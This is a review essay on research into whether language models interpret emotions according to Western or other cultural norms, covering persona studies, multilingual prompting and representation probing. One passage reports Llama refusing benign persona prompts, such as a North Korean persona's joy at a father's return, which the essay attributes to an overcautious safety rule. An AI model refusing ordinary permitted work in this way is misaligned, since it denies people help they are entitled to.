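Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested six models: a small GPT model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Phi-4, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 32B. They assigned each model three personas, described in the words Salvador's team had used to recruit participants, such as "a white American person" born and living in the United States. They used English prompts for the American persona and Spanish prompts for the other two, matching the languages used with the participants. Each model rated every combination of situation and emotion 190 times per persona, which produced 164,160 ratings. The researchers chose 190 after checking how many repetitions it took before two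 batches of answers to the same question stopped differing noticeably.

For each finding in people, a model scored +1 if it showed the same statistically significant difference, −1 if it showed the opposite, and 0 if it showed neither.

| Finding in people | GPT | Gemini | DeepSeek | Phi | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin Americans: engaging above disengaging | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
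| White Americans: disengaging above engaging | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pleasant emotions: engaging above disengaging | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| That gap is wider among Latin Americans | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unpleasant emotions: disengaging above engaging | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| That gap is wider among white Americans | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latin Americans more expressive overall | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
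| Pleasant above unpleasant | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total as printed | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The paper gives the range of possible totals as −9 to +9, but it lists only eight findings, so a perfect score would be 8. The rows for Phi add up to 0 rather than 2, and those for Qwen to 3 rather than 4.

All the totals are positive, but a model could get a positive total without knowing how the two cultures differ. A program that gave every persona identical ratings would total 3, with four findings right, one wrong and three zeros, if it rated engaging emotions above disengaging ones overall and got the order right within pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Only Qwen's printed total is higher, and its rows don't add up to that total. On the three findings that compare the size of something between the two groups, the six models were right in four cases out of 18 and reversed the difference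 in nine.

The second row matters most for the Western default, because white Americans should be the easiest group for a model with Western norms. All six models got this group's overall pattern backwards. They correctly rated white Americans as expressing friendliness more than pride, and all but Mistral correctly rated them as expressing anger more than guilt, but they got the sizes of the gaps wrong. Suppose that people rate closeness and friendliness at 4.4, pride and self-esteem at 4.1, guilt and shame at 2.0, and anger and frustration at 2.6. Engaging emotions then average 3.2 and disengaging ones 3.35. A model that rates the same four pairs at 5.4, 4.2, 1.8 and 2.2 has the right order for both the pleasant and the unpleasant emotions, but its engaging emotions average 3.6 and its disengaging ones 3.2. The six models made this kind of error. They all put pleasant engaging emotions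 further above unpleasant engaging ones than people did, and most exaggerated this gap more for the American persona than for the Latin American ones.

Five of the six models also portrayed white Americans as expressing engaging emotions more strongly than Latin Americans, the reverse of what people reported. The Spanish prompts may partly explain the errors in such comparisons between personas, since English prompts improved several of these comparisons. But they can't explain the error about white Americans, whose prompts were already in English.

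How serious that error is depends on the human result, which comes from about 200 Americans and a particular list of emotions. If the list had included three kinds of pleasant feeling and one unpleasant kind, the overall order among white Americans might have been different. The separate results for pleasant and unpleasant emotions don't depend on this mix. On those, the models did better on the direction of the gaps than on how the gaps differ between groups.

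The study also had no condition without a persona, so it shows that the models portray white Americans inaccurately, but not how they interpret emotion when the prompt mentions no culture. But if the models defaulted to white American norms, a prompt asking for those norms should have been the least likely to produce the wrong pattern.

### When the models had to choose

Bhattacharyya and colleagues wondered whether the rating format was the problem, since a model rating pride on its own can't compare it with friendliness. So they had the models choose which of two emotions, one engaging and one disengaging, a persona would express more strongly. They also had the models choose which of two people, such as a white American and a Chilean, would express a given emotion more. All the prompts were in English.

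| Model | Engaging emotion chosen for white Americans (%) | Engaging emotion chosen for Latin Americans (%) | Latin American chosen as more expressive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 55 | 61 | 74 |
| Gemini | 45 | 59 | 86 |
| DeepSeek | 54 | 70 | 82 |
| Phi | 64 | 63 | 54 |
| Mistral | 57 | 63 | 14 |
| Qwen | 69 | 97 | 2 |

For white Americans, only Gemini now chose disengaging emotions more often than engaging ones, as the human results would suggest. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the error is deeply encoded in the other models, but the results also fit a milder conclusion. Each persona had 32 different questions, so a single question that a model always answers the same way moves the result by three percentage points. GPT and DeepSeek were less than two such questions away from an even split. Each pair of emotions also seems to have appeared in only one order, so a tendency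 to pick the first or second word could have shifted the percentages.

The comparison between the first two columns is more encouraging than either column alone. Five of the six models chose engaging emotions more often for Latin Americans than for white Americans, and Phi chose them about equally often for both. The five models seem to get the order of the two groups right, but they choose engaging emotions too often for everyone.

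When asked directly, four models judged Latin Americans more expressive. Mistral and Qwen judged white Americans more expressive, although they rated Latin Americans as more expressive when scoring each group. Qwen picked the Latin American in only 2% of the choices. A model can evidently associate a nationality with an emotional style in one format and reverse the association in another, so a single questionnaire is weak evidence of the norm it has learned.

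### One common pattern

The models also agreed with themselves far more than people agree with one another. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this with the *effective number of categories*, which shows how much of the six-point scale a set of answers really uses:

N_eff = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers at point i of the scale, and the sum runs over all six points. N_eff is 1 if every answer is a 5, 2 if half the answers are 4 and half are 5, and 6 if the answers are spread evenly over the scale.

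| | United States | Mexico | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.94 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Models, average | 2.79 | 3.30 | 3.23 |

The models' answers varied least for the American persona, for which Qwen used fewer than two effective categories. When the American persona had done badly on a test, each model gave all the pleasant emotions the same rating in every repetition. People in that situation still expressed closeness and friendliness more than pride.

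Some narrowing is to be expected. Asking one model a question 190 times is more like asking one person 190 times than asking 190 people, and one person would also repeat themselves. The comparison matters because researchers increasingly use models in place of survey participants, and because American users get answers from this narrow range whatever kind of American they are.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't help. It barely changed the spread of most models' answers. Qwen's answers for the American persona spread out by 3.4 effective categories but didn't become more like those of Americans, and its total alignment score fell from 4 to 1.

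Models from different companies also gave similar ratings. The average correlation was 0.72 between two models and 0.47 between a model and people. Part of this gap may exist because people's ratings were more scattered. But the researchers also compared how often each point of the scale was used, and there too the models clustered together and apart from the human groups, except for Qwen's Latin American personas. They found no meaningful difference between models from different countries, although two of the six came from China and one from France. If each model reflected the norms of its developers' country, DeepSeek and Qwen would be expected to differ consistently from Gemini.

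The models therefore seem to share a pattern found in none of the three human groups. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that training models to please users may have biased them toward warm, friendly emotions. Their answers would then sound American because they are cheerful, but would not match what Americans report about themselves.

### Mixed feelings in Japan and the United States

Miyamoto, Uchida and Ellsworth (2010) asked Japanese and American participants to imagine situations likely to produce mixed feelings. When they imagined a success of their own, Japanese participants felt more responsible for other people's feelings than Americans did, were more inclined to try to change the situation, and were more likely to combine happiness with a fear of troubling someone. There was weaker evidence that they felt good and bad at once more often. When they imagined a failure, Japanese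 participants again felt more responsible for others, but they were less inclined than Americans to change the situation and somewhat less inclined to hold others responsible for their own feelings.

Dudy, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Cultural Representations of Emotions in LLMs through Mixed Emotion Survey*, tested five models for these seven findings. They had ChatGPT write ten new situations, such as getting a promotion while a colleague gets a warning, and gave each model the survey 80 times in English and 80 times in Japanese. They checked whether the Japanese and English answers differed in the same direction as the human answers did.

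| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings reproduced | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Findings reversed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Together the models got 16 differences right and 14 backwards, about what chance would produce, and showed no clear difference in the remaining five tests. None of the models reproduced the finding on feeling good and bad at once, though it was also among the weakest in people. Four of the five models reproduced the combination of happiness and fear of troubling others.

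These failures don't seem to come from applying American norms in both languages. That would have produced few differences between the languages, whereas the models showed a significant difference in 30 of 35 tests. With 80 nearly identical answers per language, even a trivial difference can be significant, but if the models had learned the Japanese norm, the differences should still have been in the right direction more often.

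Answers to the question about wanting to change the situation hint at what went wrong. Mistral, Gemma and Llama rated this wish higher in Japanese after both a success and a failure, while people's answers went in opposite directions for the two outcomes. The models seem to have associated Japanese with a fixed tendency and applied it whatever had happened, even though an affective norm concerns what people feel in a given situation.

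Several of the situations describe the reader as having "mixed emotions", which may have pushed the answers in both languages toward the same mixture, as Dudy and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not collect new human answers to the situations ChatGPT wrote.

They also translated the survey into six more languages, expecting the Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese answers to resemble the Japanese ones, and the French, German and Spanish answers to resemble the English ones. Across the five models, answers were similar in ten of the 30 pairings of East Asian languages and five of the 30 pairings of European languages. No model's English answers were similar to its answers in any other language. If the answers reflected a single Western norm, those in English, French and German should have been much alike.

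In an older experiment, now mainly of historical interest, Havaldar and colleagues gave GPT-3 six scenes of public praise, such as receiving an award in front of coworkers. They calculated the probability the model assigned to the continuations "I feel proud", "happy", "ashamed" and "embarrassed" in English and Japanese. Three of the scenes were about how someone else would feel. The researchers expected pride to be more probable in English and embarrassment in Japanese, but found no consistent sign of either. "Proud" was the most probable of the four words for every scene in both languages.

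In the award scene, GPT-3 assigned "proud" about 400 times the probability of "embarrassed" in English, but about 800,000 times in Japanese. The gap was larger in Japanese for all six scenes, apparently the reverse of the expected difference. This may be due to how the model builds words from fragments. It multiplies the fragments' probabilities, so a word with more fragments tends to be less probable, and Japanese words for embarrassment may need more of them. The test shows that GPT-3 did not reproduce the textbook contrast between Japan and America, but it doesn't show that the model had American norms, since nobody asked Americans how proud they would be.

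### Which emotions models assign to which countries

None of these studies covers more than eight countries or languages, but *From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) used 110 nationality personas, 22 from each of the United Nations' five regional groups. It gave four small models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini) the 7,665 accounts of emotional events in ISEAR, the 37-country survey. For each account, the models named the main emotion each persona would feel. Since every persona got the same accounts, any difference between countries came from the name of the country alone.

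Given an account of a big fight with parents, Gemma assigned anger to an American persona and sadness to a Zambian one. Across all the accounts, the models assigned shame more often to personas from the Asia-Pacific group, which runs from Saudi Arabia to Japan. They assigned fear, joy and disappointment more often to Africans, embarrassment and regret to Western Europeans and others in the Western group, and frustration and disgust to Eastern Europeans. The models sometimes differed, with Mistral assigning extra frustration to Eastern Europeans and Llama to Latin Americans. Most of the regional differences were statistically significant, but with hundreds of thousands of answers per region, even a tiny difference would be.

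Llama also refused about 6% of the prompts with Asia-Pacific personas, compared with 3% to 4% for personas from other regions. When given a North Korean persona, it refused even a prompt describing joy at a father's return home after a long illness. The other three models almost never refused, so Llama's refusals probably came from an overcautious safety rule and had little to do with emotional norms.

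Kamruzzaman and colleagues interpret these patterns as stereotypes. Whether they are right depends on the difference between a norm and a stereotype. A statement of a norm describes how common a feeling is in a group. It becomes a stereotype when someone applies it to every member, exaggerates the difference from other groups, or invents that difference.

A test that allows only one answer makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned a cultural norm or only a caricature of it. Suppose that after a certain quarrel, 45% of people in one country would mainly feel shame and 40% sadness, while in another country the figures are reversed. A perfectly informed model would answer "shame" for everyone from the first country and "sadness" for everyone from the second. Each answer is the best guess, but together the answers would make the two peoples seem quite different. To distinguish a norm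 from a caricature, researchers need to see how the model's answers are distributed, and to have answers from both countries about the same quarrel.

ISEAR participants each described events from their own lives, so the dataset doesn't record how, for example, Zambians would feel about a Swiss student's quarrel. As a result, nobody knows whether the models assigned Asian personas too much shame or about the right amount.

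The reasons the models gave are better evidence of stereotyping. When Llama answered as a Chinese person about a heated discussion with a spouse over a new house, it chose shame and cited harmony, respect for elders and Confucian values. As an Indian, it chose frustration and said both that such arguments are common in India because of family expectations and that keeping the peace is paramount there. As an American, it chose anxiety because the argument might get worse and harm the relationship. The American reason would make sense for a spouse anywhere, while the Chinese and Indian reasons rely on generalizations about the country. This is one example from a very small model, but it suggests a weaker kind of Western default, in which the model attributes Americans' emotions to their personal circumstances and other people's emotions to their culture.

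### Who feels and who interprets

For the 16 countries in the survey's data, Kamruzzaman and colleagues also had each persona choose from the seven emotions and compared its answers with the emotions participants had reported. The models did well everywhere on joy and usually on sadness, but much worse on anger, disgust and shame. Averaged over the seven emotions, accuracy was highest for Malawi (74%), followed by Honduras, Austria and Bulgaria (all about 71%). It was 66% for the United States and lowest for Norway (59%), Sweden (58%) and China (55%). The models recognised only 20% of the shame that Americans and Australians had reported, compared with 65% for Malawi.

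Another version of the test gave each persona a gender, which seemed to improve accuracy on men's anger and women's sadness. But in almost every country, the reported accuracy falls by exactly 0.03 for joy and rises by exactly 0.05 for men's anger. Real answers from 16 countries are very unlikely to produce such uniform changes, so this table is poor evidence.

The country results could reflect either the persona or the accounts. A model answering as an American might miss shame because it associates shame less with Americans, or because American students described shameful events in ways that sound like another emotion. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* separates these explanations by combining every persona with every country's accounts. For example, a model interprets a Chinese student's account in the role of a Chinese person, a Swede, a Zambian and so on through 15 nationalities.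 This produced 472,500 answers across six models.

GPT-4o's average accuracy ranged only from 72% to 75% across the national personas it took on, but from 62% to 80% depending on where the account came from.

| Country the account came from | GPT-4o's accuracy with the matching persona (%) | Average with all 15 personas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 80 | 80 |
| Austria | 81 | 80 |
| Honduras | 78 | 79 |
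| India | 79 | 78 |
| Brazil | 75 | 77 |
| United States | 72 | 73 |
| Sweden | 70 | 69 |
| Zambia | 68 | 69 |
| China | 67 | 62 |

The study's text lists China and Zambia as countries where GPT-4o's accuracy drops to 62%, but the detailed results put Zambia at 69%, the same as Sweden. GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 73% on accounts from the eight Western European and English-speaking countries and 74% on accounts from the six countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It was less accurate on American accounts than on Malawian or Indian ones.

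Matching the persona to the account brought no benefit on average. The main exception was the Chinese persona, which did five points better than the typical persona on Chinese accounts. The American persona came second on those accounts, at 65%. On American accounts, the Bulgarian persona did slightly better than the American one.

The results can't fully establish what the study's title claims, because GPT-4o was prompted to give the emotion the persona would feel but was scored against the emotion the original writer felt. If a Swede and a Chinese student would react differently to the same event, a model that correctly gave the Swede's reaction to a Chinese account would lose points. A model with good knowledge of cultural differences should therefore have scored clearly higher when the persona and the account came from the same country. GPT-4o did so only for China, so either people in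 these countries would react to the events in much the same way, or naming a nationality barely changed the model's answers, or both. ISEAR's design favours similarity, and almost anyone would infer sadness from an account of a bereavement.

The errors were also similar for every persona. The models confused guilt with shame and anger with disgust, and they called many unpleasant experiences sadness. Mistral did this so often that it correctly identified 95% of the sad experiences but also mislabelled many others as sad. No Western country is known for interpreting disgust as sadness, so these mistakes probably reflect how the models use emotion words.

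In both persona studies, the models had difficulty with China and, to a lesser extent, Sweden, but found Malawi easy. Both studies used the same survey, so these results mostly count as one finding rather than two. The survey has also been public for many years, so the models may have been trained on some of its accounts together with the answers.

### What is left of the Western default

Taken literally, the hypothesis that models interpret emotion as Western people do fails in the best tests. Models got white Americans' own pattern of social emotions backwards, matched Ethiopian answers on CuLEmo better than German ones, and interpreted American students' experiences no better than those of students in Malawi.

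The evidence is consistent with a narrower hypothesis, that models have one common way of interpreting emotion, change it too little from one country to the next, and on some questions come closer to English speakers than to others. The best evidence for the last part is CEDAR, where the models' mix of answers resembled that of English speakers and included far less embarrassment than Japanese speakers reported. But models also misjudge how strongly Americans express warmth, pride and anger, so "Western" is too broad a name for their common way of interpreting emotion. Germans and Americans also disagree on many of CuLEmo's questions, and models don't consistently match either group.

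If a model simply had American norms, its answers would need no correction for American users, and researchers could measure how far every other culture is from the United States. If models instead share a pattern that fully matches no group, researchers have to check the American answers too. The most direct check would give current models a set of situations without any country cue and compare the full distribution of their answers with the distribution in each of several countries. CuLEmo's test without country names comes closest so far, but it used models from 2024 or earlier and only the majority answer from each country.

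## Writing in a language compared with naming a country

A message in Japanese is weak evidence of the writer's culture, but few users provide stronger evidence by saying where they live. If a model adjusts its interpretation only when the prompt includes a statement like "You live in Japan", most users won't benefit from what it has learned about their country.

### One question asked four ways

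The language of the prompt and the country cue can vary separately, which gives four ways to ask any question. In 2023, Havaldar and colleagues asked GPT-4, "How would you feel about confronting your friend in their home?" For a Japanese setting, the four versions are:

| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| English | The question alone | "You live in Japan", then the question |
| Japanese | The question in Japanese | Both sentences in Japanese |

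The English question alone contains no hint of Japan, so the answer shows the model's default. Adding the country shows what the model can do when told which country to consider. The Japanese question alone is closest to what a user in Osaka would type. Comparing prompts within a row of the table isolates the effect of naming the country, and comparing them within a column isolates the effect of the language.

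Havaldar and colleagues used the English version that named the country and the Japanese version that did not. In English, GPT-4 answered that it would be nervous and anxious, but determined to resolve the issue. In Japanese, it described facing off against a friend as "a fun and exciting experience" that would deepen the friendship. The Japanese answer was marked as culturally inappropriate.

The translation probably caused much of this. The Japanese question uses the verb 対決する (*taiketsu suru*), "to face off", which often describes opponents in a match or a video game. GPT-4 seems to have interpreted the question as being about two friends playing against each other, which would make its cheerful answer reasonable. The two prompts also differ in both language and country cue, so comparing the answers can't separate their effects.

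### The 2023 user study

The example comes from a small user study, now mainly of historical interest. Havaldar and colleagues wrote 19 questions (their appendix lists 18) based on situations in Mesquita's book *Between Us*, such as turning down a neighbour's food or having one's parents move in right after the wedding. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered each in one sentence. Eight volunteers, two each for English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, rated the answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant the answer was fully what they would expect from a native speaker.

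Chinese and Japanese prompts produced less fitting answers than English prompts that named China or Japan. Havaldar and colleagues don't report such a drop for Spanish. Answers to the English prompts for American culture received the highest ratings, and naming the country made no difference. The researchers concluded that the models fail to infer from a prompt's language which culture's norms to follow.

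But the rating scale may have favoured English, because volunteers gave a single score for both content and naturalness. A Japanese answer could lose points for stiff wording, while raters had little basis for judging whether an English answer sounded like a Japanese speaker. The two Japanese raters agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.84, so the weakness they saw in the Japanese answers was probably real, but their ratings don't show how much of it was cultural.

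### CuLEmo with and without the country

Belay and colleagues tested all four combinations on CuLEmo's 400 questions. The table shows the average accuracy of the four commercial models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus), rounded to whole percentages.

| Country and local language | English alone | English, country named | Local language alone | Local language, country named |
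|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (Arabic) | 49 | 52 | 49 | 51 |
| Germany (German) | 40 | 47 | 38 | 43 |
| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 49 | 52 | 45 | 43 |
| India (Hindi) | 37 | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| Mexico (Spanish) | 60 | 61 | 62 | 63 |
| Average | 47 | 50 | 46 | 48 |

Naming the country raised these models' scores by about three points in English and one point in the local languages. The largest gains were for Germany, where 87% of the correct answers are "neutral". Mentioning Germany apparently led the models to predict "neutral" more often, since they could hardly have gained six points there otherwise.

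Six smaller open models also took both versions of the test. Across all ten models and five local languages, naming the country added one point on average. The gain was three points in German, about one in Arabic, and half a point or less in Hindi, Spanish and Amharic. In English, naming the country lowered the open models' average. Most of that loss came from Llama 3.2 3B, which dropped by 16 to 21 points for every country except India and the United States.

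Belay and colleagues describe much larger benefits from naming the country in local-language prompts. The next table compares their five examples with the accuracies they report.

| Model and language | Stated gain | Accuracy without country (%) | Accuracy with country (%) | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 1 | 64 | 65 | +1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Arabic | 5 | 54 | 56 | +2 |
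| Ministral-8B, German | 6 | 67 | 72 | +5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Amharic | 9 | 53 | 49 | −4 |
| GPT-4, Hindi | 21 | 41 | 40 | −1 |

The stated gains for Hindi, Amharic and German seem to come from comparing two different tasks. In Hindi, GPT-4 scored 62% when it only had to choose between positive, negative and neutral, and 41% on the other task, a difference of 21 points. The same subtraction gives exactly 9 points for Claude in Amharic and 6 for Ministral in German. The easier task, rather than the country cue, produced most of these gains.

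Naming the country in Amharic or Hindi prompts made almost no difference to accuracy on average, which doesn't support Belay and colleagues' claim that the country name is crucial, especially for languages with less training text. Their results better support their practical advice to write in English and name the country. That combination gave the commercial models their best average accuracy, mainly because of the results for Ethiopia and Germany.

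### A weak hint and a strong one

Naming a country has made a much bigger difference in tests of cultural facts. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". Most pumpkins in Japan are green, and GPT-4o answered "green" when the question mentioned Japan.

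Veselovsky and colleagues then tested seven models in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, largely with questions that offered one American and one local answer, such as two first names. Naming the country in English usually beat using the local language alone by more than ten points, and by 68 points for one small model in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. Putting a single local word, such as the name of a dish, city or currency, before the local-language question made the gap much smaller, so the models had the knowledge and one extra hint was often enough to elicit it.

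Real messages often contain such hints. Someone describing a quarrel over a restaurant bill may well mention yen or pesos. CEDAR's stories leave out place names and nationalities, so models may do somewhat better with real users than their CEDAR scores suggest. The improvement isn't certain, since *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports that models can work out a user's culture from indirect cues and still not use it in their answers. Adding one local word to each CEDAR story would be an easy way to test this.

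Naming a country also seems to change a model's answers about emotions less than its answers about facts or values. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, found that naming a country moved seven of eight models closer to that country's answers on a survey of cultural values, although the models still had difficulty with Japan and China. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), giving models personas from the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark and Japan hardly changed their appraisals of emotional situations. One possible reason is that people write a lot about a country and its values, but much less about how everyday events, such as a guest arriving late, make them feel.

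In Veselovsky and colleagues' tests, naming the country also made the stories that models wrote more alike and more stereotyped. A user who adds "I live in Turkey" may get a reply that fits people in Turkey better on average but fits that user worse.

### English instructions for Japanese scenes

Dai and colleagues instead kept CEDAR's scenes in one language and changed the language of the surrounding prompt, which holds the instruction and the list of 14 emotions. No version named a country. They tested Gemma 3 27B and the small Qwen3-VL-8B, and found that English prompts gave the best results overall.

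Gemma's scores on the 400 Japanese picture items are the most surprising. The model answered 30.46% correctly with Japanese prompts, 39.30% with Arabic prompts and 44.14% with English prompts. The pictures, the Japanese text and the correct answers were the same each time.

Gemma's low score in Japanese is poor evidence that it lacks Japanese affective norms, at least for this model and these pictures. With everything in English, the model scored 48% on the English version of the picture items, 18 points more than with everything in Japanese. Switching only the prompt from Japanese to English cut that gap to four points, so Gemma could predict many of the Japanese answers it had missed.

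Dai and colleagues suggest that matching the prompt to the language of the scene may bring out stereotypes about that culture. But the obvious stereotype, that Japanese people are easily embarrassed, would lead models to choose embarrassment too often, and on CEDAR's stories they chose it far too rarely in Japanese. Dai and colleagues also suggest that models reason through English as an intermediate step. That could explain why English prompts work best, but not why Arabic prompts beat Japanese ones by nine points on Japanese material.

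The wording of the emotion list may explain more. Japanese annotators chose "contentment" for 108 of the 400 picture items and "amusement" for only 19. The Japanese prompt translates "amusement" as 楽しみ (*tanoshimi*), an everyday word for enjoyment or something to look forward to. A model could easily pick it for a pleasant scene that annotators labelled 満足 (*manzoku*), "contentment". If the English and Arabic words separate the two feelings more clearly, Gemma would score higher with those prompts without understanding Japanese people any better. Counting its answers under each prompt would show whether this happened.

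### Mexican and Chilean personas in Spanish and English

In their main experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues used Spanish prompts for the Mexican and Chilean personas and English prompts for the white American persona. They then repeated the Mexican and Chilean part in English. Both versions stated the persona's nationality, citizenship and country of birth, so only the language changed.

All six models matched the human findings better in English than in Spanish, with total scores one to four points higher. The whole improvement came from the three findings that compare Latin Americans with white Americans. Across these 18 cases (six models, three findings each), the models were right in four with Spanish prompts and 13 with English prompts, and the number of cases in which they reversed the human difference fell from nine to four. GPT and Gemini got all three comparisons right in English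 and scored 6 out of 8 in total. A program that gave every persona the same ratings could score 3, so these two models evidently encode some information about how the groups differ.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that models encode knowledge of Latin American cultures better in English than in Spanish. A simpler explanation may be that using Spanish changes the ratings whatever the persona's culture. Because the main experiment mixed languages, such an effect would look like a difference between cultures. If a model rated every emotion half a point lower in Spanish, for example, the Mexican and Chilean personas would seem less expressive than the American one, even if the model rated them as more expressive when all three used the same language. Gemini and DeepSeek did reverse in this way, rating Americans as more expressive when the languages were mixed and Latin Americans as more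 expressive when the language was the same.

Giving the American persona the questionnaire in Spanish would show what caused the earlier errors. If its ratings shifted by the same amount, the errors would have come from mixing languages, and there would be no reason to think that Spanish prompts draw on less knowledge about Mexico. Either way, the English version is a fairer test of what the personas add, because all three answer in the same language.

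### Where the local language did better

In CuLEmo, when the prompt named Mexico, seven of the 11 models scored higher in Spanish than in English, three scored lower and one scored the same. The commercial models scored slightly higher with Spanish prompts that named no country than with English prompts that named Mexico. Belay and colleagues write that local-language prompts that name the country also tend to work best for German, but only three of the 11 models scored higher in German than in English. Ministral-8B was the main exception, with 72% in German and 58% in English.

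Even writing in Amharic seemed to help some models. When the prompt named no country, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53% in Amharic and 49% in English, and Gemini scored 52% and 48%. These four-point differences on 400 questions could be due to chance, but they are also consistent with the models using the language as a hint about Ethiopia. GPT-4, which had trouble reading Amharic, scored 27% in that language.

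Studies of values more clearly support prompting in the local language. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Chinese prompts and Chinese personas each brought models' answers on moral and social questions closer to those of Chinese participants. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that GPT-4.1's answers aligned strongly with those from China when it was prompted in Chinese, while the older GPT-4o's answers moved only slightly closer and still aligned more with those from the United States.

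*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested the four combinations on individualist and collectivist values. Naming the country had a large effect on all three models. Claude's answers moved a little further toward collectivism when the prompt was also in the local language. The shift isn't necessarily an improvement, since a model can become more collectivist than the people it is meant to describe.

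*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) found that models prompted in Chinese did not show the style of thinking psychologists expect of Chinese speakers when relating words to one another. A prompt's language can apparently change the opinions a model expresses without changing how it connects ideas.

### Why English prompts might work better

Weaker instruction-following outside English is the best explanation for some of the worst scores, such as Ministral's 6% in Arabic on CuLEmo. This explanation is less convincing for Spanish, which all the larger models handle well. It also doesn't easily explain why Gemma did better on Japanese scenes with Arabic instructions than with Japanese instructions.

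A model that reasons through English may lose something whenever it converts a question from another language. Models' internal computations provide more direct evidence on whether this happens than accuracy scores, which show only that English often works better. That result would also be consistent with several other explanations.

Much of what people write about a culture for outsiders is in English, including travel guides, etiquette advice and psychology papers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think English text may contain more indirect information about Latin American culture than Spanish text does. If so, naming a country should help more in English than in the local language. It did for the commercial models in CuLEmo, but only by about two points on average, and not clearly for Mexico.

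Bhattacharyya and colleagues also point out that many Latin Americans are bilingual. This seems the weakest explanation for their own result, because the Mexicans and Chileans in the original study answered in Spanish. Bilingualism could matter more in the 2023 user study, whose Chinese and Japanese volunteers had to know English well enough to rate English answers. People who know English that well may have norms somewhat closer to those in English text.

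Poor translation deserves as much attention as the other explanations. CuLEmo, CEDAR and the 2023 study all translated their questions from English, and errors like the awkward verb for "confronting" could lower scores in every language except English. The better Chinese scores in the study by Lv and colleagues, whose items were apparently written in Chinese, fit this explanation.

A better experiment would vary four parts of the prompt separately: the instruction, the emotion words, the situation and the country cue. If Gemma regained its lost points on Japanese scenes when only the emotion words were in English, the translation of those words would have caused the loss. If it regained them only when the whole instruction was in English, difficulty following the instruction would be the more likely cause. The experiment would also have native speakers write half of the situations in their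 own language, which would then be translated into English. If an advantage for English disappeared on those situations, the translation would have caused that advantage.

It is harder to separate how well a model reasons in English from what it learned from English text, because nobody knows exactly what a large model has read about Mexico. To get around this, researchers could invent customs and train a model on Spanish text describing how people on a fictional island feel when a guest brings food, and on English text describing how the same people feel when a guest brings nothing. They could then ask the model about both customs in both languages. If it answered better in English even about the custom it had learned in Spanish, it would be reasoning better in English. If it answered best about each custom in the language it had learned it in, the language of the training text would matter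 more.

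## What models' internal representations of emotion contain

When a model misjudges how a Mexican or Japanese person would feel, its answer doesn't show whether it lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to use it, or whether it used English as an intermediate step. Researchers try to find out by examining the model's internal representations.

A model represents each fragment of text as a list of numbers, which it recalculates in a series of steps called layers. The last layer determines the probability of each possible next fragment. In a middle layer, the numbers for "frustrated" contain what the model has computed so far about that word in its sentence. Most of the research uses open models with about eight billion parameters, because outsiders can't see the internal numbers of leading commercial models.

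### Distances, networks, probes and steering

The simplest method measures distances between the lists of numbers a model uses to represent different emotion words. Researchers can extend this to a whole vocabulary by linking the closest words into a network, then using an algorithm to look for clusters. Both methods show how a model arranges emotion words, but not why two words are close. Words with opposite meanings can be close because people use them in similar sentences.

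If a probe correctly predicts a property such as valence for new words, the model's internal numbers contain that information, but the model may not use it. For instance, a probe might distinguish Mexican from Peninsular Spanish in a model that gives speakers of both the same advice.

Steering tests whether changing a model's internal numbers changes its output. A researcher might subtract the numbers for "hate" from those for "love", add the difference to the model's internal numbers while it writes, and check whether the text becomes more loving. If it does, the direction from "hate" to "love" can influence what the model writes. But the model may not normally rely on that direction, because steering can push the numbers outside the range that ordinary text produces.

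*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, examined how the company's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents 171 English emotion words. The model wrote short stories about characters feeling each emotion, and the researchers recorded its internal activations as it read the stories back. Anthropic reports that the resulting patterns affect the model's behaviour.

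To prove that a model uses a cultural difference, researchers would have to find the difference in its internal representations, match it to a difference between people, and show that changing the representation changes how the model interprets a situation. Existing studies cover the first two steps much better than the third.

### Separate and multilingual models in 2023

The first study to look for cultural differences in this way is now mainly of historical interest. Havaldar and colleagues used small models from the RoBERTa family, which represent text but don't hold conversations. They compared four models, each trained mainly on one language, with XLM-RoBERTa, which was trained on many.

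Two models' internal numbers can't be compared directly, because each model uses its own coordinates. The researchers therefore compared the distances between words. Suppose that an English and a Spanish model place three emotions at these distances:

| Pair of emotions | English model | Spanish model |
|---|---|---|
| Frustrated and angry | 2 | 4 |
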